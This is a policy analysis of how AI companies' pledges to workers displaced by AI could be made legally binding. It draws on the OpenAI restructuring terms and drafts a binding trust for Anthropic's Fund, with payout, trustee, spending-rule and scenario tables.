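When a charity misuses its money, the state attorney general can sue, as Pennsylvania's did over the sale of Hershey, but the people the charity was supposed to help usually can't. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity".

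#### The OpenAI terms

OpenAI at first planned to free its business from the nonprofit's control. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024. In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* that the petitioners had misunderstood its plans. By then it had agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge. Both attorneys general imposed further conditions before letting the restructuring go ahead in October 2025.

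Several conditions concern control of the company. Only the nonprofit can appoint and remove the company's directors, as long as it keeps a special class of stock. On safety and security issues, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. A committee of the nonprofit can halt the release of a model.

The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI also makes the conditions easier to enforce:

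- The nonprofit must give 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission or a reduction in its own rights.
- Bonta's office can hire experts to review such a transaction, and the nonprofit pays.
- Senior people from the company must be available to meet the office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year.
- The company must publish a report on its progress at least once a year.
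- A San Francisco court settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

In return, Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring, which was valuable to OpenAI. That exchange gives the state a much stronger claim than the public has when a company announces a promise voluntarily. The 21 days also matter, although they aren't a veto. In the Hershey case, the attorney general needed only a few weeks to get a court order against the sale.

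The terms do much less to get money to displaced workers. They set no minimum payout and no date for one, and they don't mention people who lose work to AI. The memorandum refers to OpenAI's commitment to "creating jobs", but only in its introduction. If the OpenAI Foundation spent everything on medical research, Bonta would have little basis to sue it for giving nothing to translators who had lost work to AI.

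#### How far to rely on them

Critics and supporters of the deal disagree mainly about whether anyone will use these powers. Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because no one had seen it impose its values on the business. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the restructuring, counted 20 concessions and judged the result a substantial improvement on the first proposal, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

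A later attorney general could relax the California terms, since both sides can agree to change or end them. One critic told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might ask for this if its structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price. Attorneys general are also elected in both states, and they have other work. In a 2016 study, Cindy Lott and colleagues counted only about 355 full-time staff overseeing charities across all the states.

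Private plaintiffs have found it hard to enforce these promises themselves. Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, sued over its move away from its nonprofit origins. A jury ruled against him in May 2026, even though he had far more money for lawyers than any group of laid-off workers would have.

Anthropic's Fund is largely outside this system, because it belongs to a business and isn't a charity. An attorney general could sue under consumer protection law, but would have to show that the company's statements about the pledge misled the public. Announcing a plan and later changing it isn't necessarily deceptive, especially when the prospectus reserves the board's discretion. If Anthropic moved the shares to a charity, the state could supervise how the charity used them, but the state would still need a clear purpose to enforce, such as paying people who have lost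 work to AI.

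## Drafting a pledge that binds, with a worked example

No AI company or founder has yet promised money in a form that a person who loses work to AI could collect. The table rates five pledges on the six questions, from the perspective of the people each pledge might help. "Unknown" means that the public documents don't settle the point.

| Question | Anthropic's Fund | Anthropic founders' pledge | Anthropic's employee match | OpenAI Foundation's stake | Musk's SpaceX shares |
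|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is anyone owed anything? | Weak: no recipients chosen | Weak: a statement of intent | Partial: staff who gave up shares may have a contract | Partial: it must serve a charitable purpose, but owes no particular person | Weak: a promised gift |
| Is there money behind it? | Partial: 846.8 million shares, all in Anthropic | Partial: the founders own the shares but can't sell most of them yet | Unknown: whether Anthropic has set aside enough shares | Strong: about 26% of OpenAI | Unknown: whether Musk has set any shares aside |
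| What if the company fails or is sold? | Weak: creditors or a buyer would get the Fund | Partial: a sale would leave cash to give, a failure nothing | Partial: charities keep what they have already received | Partial: the Foundation would collect in a sale but not in a failure | Unknown: no published terms |
| Can the promiser back out? | Weak: the board controls every payment | Weak: revocable | Partial: harder once staff have given shares | Partial: OpenAI can't take the stake back, but the Foundation can pick other causes | Weak: nothing binds him |
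| Is the money out of reach? | Weak: Anthropic owns the Fund | Weak: the founders keep the shares | Partial: only after a charity has them | Partial: separate in law, but the boards overlap | Weak: no transfer yet |
| Who can sue, and for what? | Weak: no outsider can demand payment | Weak: nobody | Partial: probably staff, for the match | Partial: attorneys general, for misuse | Weak: probably nobody |

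Canelakes cites an estimate that Anthropic's employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which would bring roughly $53 billion in matching shares at a price of $95. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of that will go to people who lose work. The Fund's promised governance terms could raise several of its ratings if the company gives up control.

### Eight drafting choices

Suppose Anthropic committed the Fund's 846.8 million shares to displaced workers on binding terms. At the $83 offering price, the shares are worth $70.3 billion, enough to pay $15,000 a year for two years to about 2.3 million people.

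#### Who counts as displaced

A test of whether AI caused the job loss would be very hard to apply. Investigators for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a federal programme that ran from 1962 to 2022, faced a similar question about foreign competition. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) report in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* that the investigators could subpoena confidential records but still needed considerable discretion to separate the effects of trade from those of automation. The investigators approved 60.6% of petitions.

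A private fund couldn't subpoena anyone. Employers might also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or hide its role to avoid bad publicity. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. A bipartisan Senate bill would improve federal tracking of such layoffs (Fortune, 2026), but a fund can't count on it passing.

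The fund could instead pay anyone who loses a long-held job. *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) defines these workers as employees aged 20 or over who had at least three years in a job and lost it because the employer closed or moved, had too little work or abolished the position. An administrator could check this from ordinary records. But the test would also cover people who lost their jobs in a housing slump, and would leave out freelance translators and young people whom employers never hire.

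A reasonable compromise is to apply the Bureau's test only in occupations where employment or pay has fallen sharply. The trustees would list these occupations each year from official statistics. Freelancers in them would qualify if their taxable income fell at least 30% below its three-year average. Nobody would have to prove that AI was responsible. A worker who lost her job to AI in an otherwise thriving occupation would get nothing, which is unfair, but the fund could decide most claims within weeks.

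The test relies on American records, so it also excludes the translator in Manila. A fund could set aside a fixed percentage for charities abroad to help people like her, but that money would come out of payments to Americans.

#### What triggers payment

An automatic trigger stops a company from postponing payments until it feels ready. A bill that Senate Democrats introduced in October 2026 shows one way to write such a trigger. Under the bill, jobless benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5% (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*).

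That threshold would suit a general recession better than the decline of particular trades. The American labour force has about 170 million people, so if all 2.3 million people the fund could support lost their jobs, unemployment would rise by only about 1.4 percentage points. A trigger based on Anthropic's value would be worse, because the fund would pay nothing if a rival's products displaced the workers.

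The fund should therefore start paying individuals on a fixed date, say a year after the transfer, and use a wider trigger only to speed up spending. In ordinary years it could spend up to 5% of its assets. If employment across the listed occupations fell by more than 5% in a year, the ceiling would rise to 20%. This formula could misfire, and careful trustees might dislike it for that reason, but a board free to decide when things were bad enough could wait too long.

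#### Who holds the shares

If the shares stayed in Anthropic's LLC, the company could pay anyone for any reason, but creditors and later boards could also get at the money. An irrevocable trust prevents that. The drafters would then have to decide whether to make it charitable.

A private trust could compensate people regardless of need, but American law generally requires it to have beneficiaries whom a court can identify, and "everyone who loses work to AI" is probably too vague. A charitable trust can serve an open class of people, pays little tax on its gains, and is supervised by an attorney general. Its payments must relieve need, so it would have to set an income limit, as Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) did when it restricted wage insurance to people who earned no more than $50,000 in their new job. The charitable form is probably the better choice, because the people it excludes,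 such as laid-off lawyers, have savings to live on.

#### How fast the trust sells

Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's prospectus to mean the company will pay no dividends, so the trust will need to sell shares to pay anyone. Selling slowly would capture more growth but leave recipients dependent on one company for longer.

A charitable trust with a single corporate donor would normally count as a private foundation. Because the founders' special share already exceeds the 20% limit on holdings, tax law would probably give the trust five years to sell. It could sell a fifth of the shares each year, or about 169 million, which is around a sixth of the number sold in the public offering. The proceeds would go into government bonds and a fund that tracks the whole stock market.

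The trust deed should fix this schedule, so that the trustees can't keep waiting for a better price.

#### Who appoints the trustees

If Anthropic chose all the trustees, they would understand AI, but they might hesitate to sell its stock or sue it. Trustees who pick their own successors are more independent, but they answer to nobody. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust works this way, with one-year terms that Zinner says are renewable without limit. A trustee who wants another year has a reason to avoid annoying the other trustees, so a single six-year term would be safer.

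Unions are another possibility. In *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, Hertel-Fernandez (2026) proposes that they run a revamped system of unemployment benefits and retraining, which would also help them organise workers. Unions know the trades involved and have experience bargaining with large companies. But he also notes that union membership is at a historic low, so most recipients would have had no part in choosing the people in charge.

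A mixed board of seven trustees would reduce these problems. A labour federation and a bipartisan association of governors could each name two trustees, and Anthropic could name one. Those five would choose two more with experience managing large investments. Anthropic's trustee could advise on where AI was heading but wouldn't vote on share sales or lawsuits against the company.

#### Who may sue

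The trustees need the right to demand any shares Anthropic still owes, and the contract should say that a court may order delivery. The trustees might be slow to sue, because a lawsuit could lower the price of the stock they hold. The contract could therefore name a second enforcer, such as a retired judge with a budget of $10 million a year, who could sue the company or the trustees.

Giving every displaced worker a right to sue would put more pressure on the trust, but it would be expensive. If one in twenty of the 2.3 million recipients went to court and each case cost the trust $5,000, the total would be almost $600 million, enough to support about 20,000 people. Instead, applicants who were refused could appeal to an independent arbitrator. Once the trust approved someone, she would have an enforceable right to her $30,000, and the trust would have to put that sum in safe assets the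 same day. This would prevent the trust from doing what Studebaker's pension plan did, which was to promise more than it had.

#### What happens on a merger or insolvency

A transfer made now would be fairly safe from creditors, who would struggle to show that Anthropic was insolvent. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand before the public offering, and Zinner reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion more from the offering and a private sale alongside it. Creditors might find it easier to challenge a gift made in five years, when hundreds of billions of dollars in computing bills are falling due.

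In a merger, the trust would receive the same price as other shareholders for any shares it still held. The further 2% contributions need a separate clause, because a buyer could take the company off the stock market just before the price reached a threshold. The contract could make part of the next contribution due on any sale. Suppose a buyer offers $110 a share. That is 65% of the way from $83 to the first threshold of $124.50, so the trust would receive 65% of the next 360 million shares, worth about $26 billion. This would make the takeover about 1.3% more expensive, which might put off a few buyers but would remove the incentive to buy just before a threshold. The same clause should apply if the company licenses most of its technology or moves most of its staff to another firm.

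#### How the terms may change

A pledge that can't be amended could become useless. Inflation will reduce the value of the $15,000, and the list of occupations will go out of date within a few years. But a general power to amend would let later boards or trustees undo the pledge a little at a time.

The drafters can make some terms easier to change than others. Five of the seven trustees could change the amounts and eligibility rules after 90 days' public notice. Only a court could change the number of shares or the purpose of helping people who have lost work, and only if the original terms had become impossible or pointless.

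Anthropic's duty to make further contributions would go into its charter, where the founders' votes could normally remove it. To prevent that, the trust could hold a special share whose only power was to veto such a change. Anthropic already uses a special class of shares as the foundation of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The founders and employees together can overrule that trust, but they should not be able to overrule the new share's veto.

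### What $70 billion buys

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) counts 3.3 million people who lost jobs they had held for at least three years between January 2023 and December 2025, or about 1.1 million a year from all causes. At that rate, the trust could support everyone displaced over a little more than two years. If the share price halved before the trust sold any shares, it could support about 1.2 million people, roughly the number displaced in one year.

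The $30,000 per person is close to what the government has spent on similar help. Hyman, Kovak and Leive report that TAA spent $9.2 billion on 341,311 workers between 2009 and 2022, mostly on training and extended unemployment benefits. That is about $27,000 per worker.

A $30,000 payment is much less than displaced workers lose on average. *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets* (2023), which uses Swedish records, finds that they earned 24% less than similar workers after one year and 8% less after ten. If the gap closed steadily, someone who had earned $50,000 would lose about $80,000 over the decade, and the payment would cover roughly the first two and a half years of that loss. People who stay out of work lose far more than the average.

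#### Wage insurance

Wage insurance could make the money go further. Under TAA, workers aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job could claim half the difference in pay for up to two years, capped at $10,000. The average recipient claimed about $5,600. At that rate, $70 billion would pay for more than 12 million claims.

Hyman, Kovak and Leive estimated the effect by comparing workers just above and just below the age limit. Other benefits also change at 50, so they subtracted the difference between the same age groups at firms whose petitions had failed. Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years, and earned over $18,000 more over four years, not counting the subsidy. The gain came mostly from returning to work sooner, and the researchers found no sign that people settled for worse jobs.

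The programme paid for itself because the government collected more tax and spent less on unemployment benefits. The researchers put this gain at $10,818 per eligible worker, against a likely cost of about $3,100. A private trust would bear the cost while governments kept the gain, so it could reasonably ask states to put some of that money into the scheme.

Wage insurance doesn't help someone who can't find a job. The evidence also comes from a small programme for older workers, and the researchers warn that wages and hiring might respond differently if millions of people were eligible. Suppose two thirds of the trust's recipients found work and claimed $5,600 each, while the rest received the full $30,000. The average cost would be about $13,700, and the trust could help 5.1 million people. If only a third found work, it could help 3.2 million.

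#### Retraining

The evidence on retraining is less settled. *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining* (Jacobs, 2025) reviews decades of American programmes and finds little reason for confidence in them. A randomised trial of a large federal programme, which ran from 1987 to 1992, found no significant gain in employment or earnings. A later trial found that one-to-one job counselling helped, but that training added nothing over 30 months.

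Newer results are better. Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, compared trainees with similar people who had received only help with their job search. Among workers from occupations highly exposed to AI, the earnings gain from training rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 by 2022–2024. An extra $12,000 a year would soon cover the cost of most courses. But this wasn't a randomised trial, and more motivated people may have chosen to train. Most of the gain came from moving into work less exposed to AI, which may become harder to find as models improve.

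The trust should let people spend their payments on training without requiring it. TAA required most of its participants to train to keep their extended benefits, and Jacobs cites a study in which participants earned slightly less than comparable workers even four years after losing their jobs.

### Spending the money or keeping it

The trust could spend everything within a few years or pay out 5% a year and try to last forever. The table assumes the trust has already sold its shares for $70 billion, earns 5% a year after inflation, and sets aside $30,000 for each new recipient at the end of the year.

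| Spending rule | New recipients a year | Total after 10 years | Total after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend it all in 5 years | 540,000 | 2.7 million | 2.7 million |
| Spend it all in 10 years | 300,000 | 3.0 million | 3.0 million |
| Pay out 5% a year | 117,000 | 1.2 million | 3.5 million |

The 5% rule takes about 26 years to help as many people as the ten-year plan. It would reach only about one in nine of the long-tenured workers who now lose their jobs each year. If most of the job losses from AI come within a decade, a permanent fund would still be holding most of its money when the displaced workers needed it. If the losses come slowly, or a second wave follows the first, a fund that had spent everything would have nothing for workers who lose their jobs later.

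Nobody can say which is more likely, so the trust has two spending ceilings. At 20%, it could take on about 470,000 people in the first year. Four years in a row at that rate would use up roughly half of its assets, even with a 5% return, leaving the rest for people who lost their jobs later.

### If the further 2% were a duty

Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company to the trust's stake each time the share price rises by half. The next table shows what the stake would be worth if the trust kept every share. It treats each addition as 360 million shares and ignores growth in the total number of shares.

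| Share price | Original shares only | With every addition | Value of the latest addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| $83 | $70 billion | $70 billion | None |
| $124.50 | $105 billion | $150 billion | $45 billion |
| $186.75 | $158 billion | $293 billion | $67 billion |
| $280.13 | $237 billion | $540 billion | $101 billion |

The three additions would raise the stake from 5% of the company to about 11%, and more than double its value at the highest price. If the board were free to choose and equally likely to make or refuse each addition, the stake's expected value at $280 would be about $388 billion. Requiring the board to make all three would add about $150 billion to that. The gap could easily be larger, because each addition costs shareholders more than the one before, and a board that approved one worth $45 billion might refuse one worth $101 billion.

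Directors could fairly object that the company might reach a threshold just as it needed new investors. The contract could let Anthropic postpone a contribution for up to two years, but require it to add 5% more shares for each year of delay. It could also cap total contributions to the trust at 15% of the company, so that investors could work out the worst case. The thresholds would have to adjust for stock splits, because a two-for-one split would halve the share price and otherwise put the next contribution out of reach.

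### Three possible futures

The redesigned pledge would perform very differently depending on who wins the AI race and how many people lose work. In each column below, the trust sells a fifth of its original shares every year for five years, and additions are mandatory. The prices and numbers of people are invented, and the calculations leave out investment returns.

| | Anthropic prospers, many displaced | A rival wins, many displaced | Few displaced |
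|---|---|---|---|
| Price at the five yearly sales | $100, $130, $180, $240, $300 | $83, $60, $40, $25, $15 | $80, $70, $60, $50, $40 |
| Original shares raise | $161 billion | $38 billion | $51 billion |
| Additions, at the final price | $324 billion | None | None |
| People displaced | 10 million | 10 million | 500,000 |
| Cost at $30,000 each | $300 billion | $300 billion | $15 billion |
| Result | Everyone covered, $185 billion left | One person in eight covered | Everyone covered, $36 billion left |

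When Anthropic prospers, the trust's ability to support all 10 million people depends on the duty to add shares, because the original shares alone would support only about 5.4 million. In practice the trust would also have trouble paying early claimants, since most of its money would arrive late. It could borrow against the shares it was due to receive, though lenders would charge for the risk.

If few people lose work, the main danger is waste or a quarrel over the surplus. Anthropic might want the money back, and the trustees might keep widening the list of occupations to justify their jobs. The trust deed should name a second purpose, such as wage insurance for people displaced for any reason, and set a condition for switching to it. A sensible condition would be fifteen years without a sharp fall in employment in the listed occupations.

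The hardest case is one in which a rival wins, because the need is just as great but most of the money is gone. The rival's success would be putting people out of work and lowering Anthropic's share price, so Anthropic's board would have little to add even if it wanted to. The rival would have plenty of money but would owe none of it. Anthropic would also have its strongest reason to fight over any shares it hadn't delivered.

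Selling early helps a good deal here. If the trust had kept all its shares until the end, it would have had $13 billion, enough to support about 420,000 people, a third as many as with early sales. But however Anthropic words its pledge, it can't give the trust a share of the winner's profits.

### Pooling across companies

A fund that held stock from several AI companies could reach them. Suppose Anthropic and one equally strong rival each gave half as much stock, $35 billion, on the same terms. One company follows the first column of the table and the other follows the second. The fund would collect about $261 billion whichever company won, enough for 8.7 million of the 10 million people.

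If Anthropic made the whole pledge alone and had an even chance of winning, the trust would collect either $485 billion or $38 billion, which averages to the same $261 billion. But money beyond $300 billion helps nobody in this example, so the trust would support only 5.6 million people on average. Pooling would help about three million more people without costing the companies more on average.

Pooling would help little if competition wiped out profits across the industry, or if the winner was a Chinese lab or a start-up that had never joined the pool. In those cases, selling early and buying the whole stock market would protect recipients better.

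Recruiting members would be harder than running the fund. A company that expects to win has little reason to share the risk, while one that expects to lose would be glad to join, so the best time to sign is while the leading companies are still close together. The pool could start once any three of the five largest had agreed, so that no single company could veto it. Each member would hand over a fixed number of shares at the start and would owe nothing more if another member left. In the miners' health funds, the coal companies that stayed had to pay more when others left.

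AI companies have already pooled small sums of money. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI join $500 million AI jobs push* (2026) reports that a new group called Raise Us had secured $500 million from Anthropic, OpenAI and companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Bank of America, and hoped to reach $1 billion. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big companies aim to ease AI transition for American workers*, the group will start with pilot programmes in Utah, Arkansas, Maryland and Connecticut, and hopes to test wage insurance. Its head, the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, said she knew of no earlier case of competing technology companies funding such work together.

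The sum would support fewer than 17,000 people at $30,000 each, so Raise Us is better suited to testing what works than to replacing incomes. It also shows that rivals will contribute to a common fund when the amounts are modest, but cash grants are little evidence of whether they would give up 5% of their stock.

A tax would also cover companies that refused to join the pool. The economist Harry Holzer told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a tax on excess profits was possible if the companies began making money "hand over fist". The pool could reduce members' later contributions to account for such a tax, as the Windfall Clause would. Otherwise companies might put off signing until they saw what Congress did.

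### What binding terms cost

The main drawback for the company is lost flexibility. Once it had transferred the shares, Anthropic couldn't use them to fight a pandemic, pay its computing bills or fund a better idea for helping workers. A board that believed it had a more important use for $70 billion would have to find the money elsewhere. But the power to redirect the money is why the present Fund is worth so little to a displaced worker.

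Giving early would also waste tax relief. American companies can generally deduct gifts worth up to a tenth of their taxable income each year and carry any excess forward for five years. Suppose Anthropic earned $20 billion a year in taxable income and the trust qualified. Anthropic could deduct at most $12 billion of the $70 billion over six years, saving about $2.5 billion at the 21% corporate rate. Deducting the whole gift would save almost $15 billion, but Anthropic would have to spread it over 35 years at $2 billion a year, and the workers would bear the risk in the meantime.

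Shareholders would feel the dilution sooner. An investor with 1% of Anthropic would hold about 0.95% after the first transfer, and closer to 0.9% after three additions. The additions would dilute investors only if the share price had already risen by half.

Binding terms would probably deter some companies from signing. At the invented failure rates used earlier, a revocable promise is worth 22% of its face value and a binding one 74%. Two binding pledges of $70 billion each would therefore be worth $104 billion, against $77 billion for five revocable ones, so recipients could lose three of five signatories and still be better off. However, a pool of two would be more likely to miss the company that wins.
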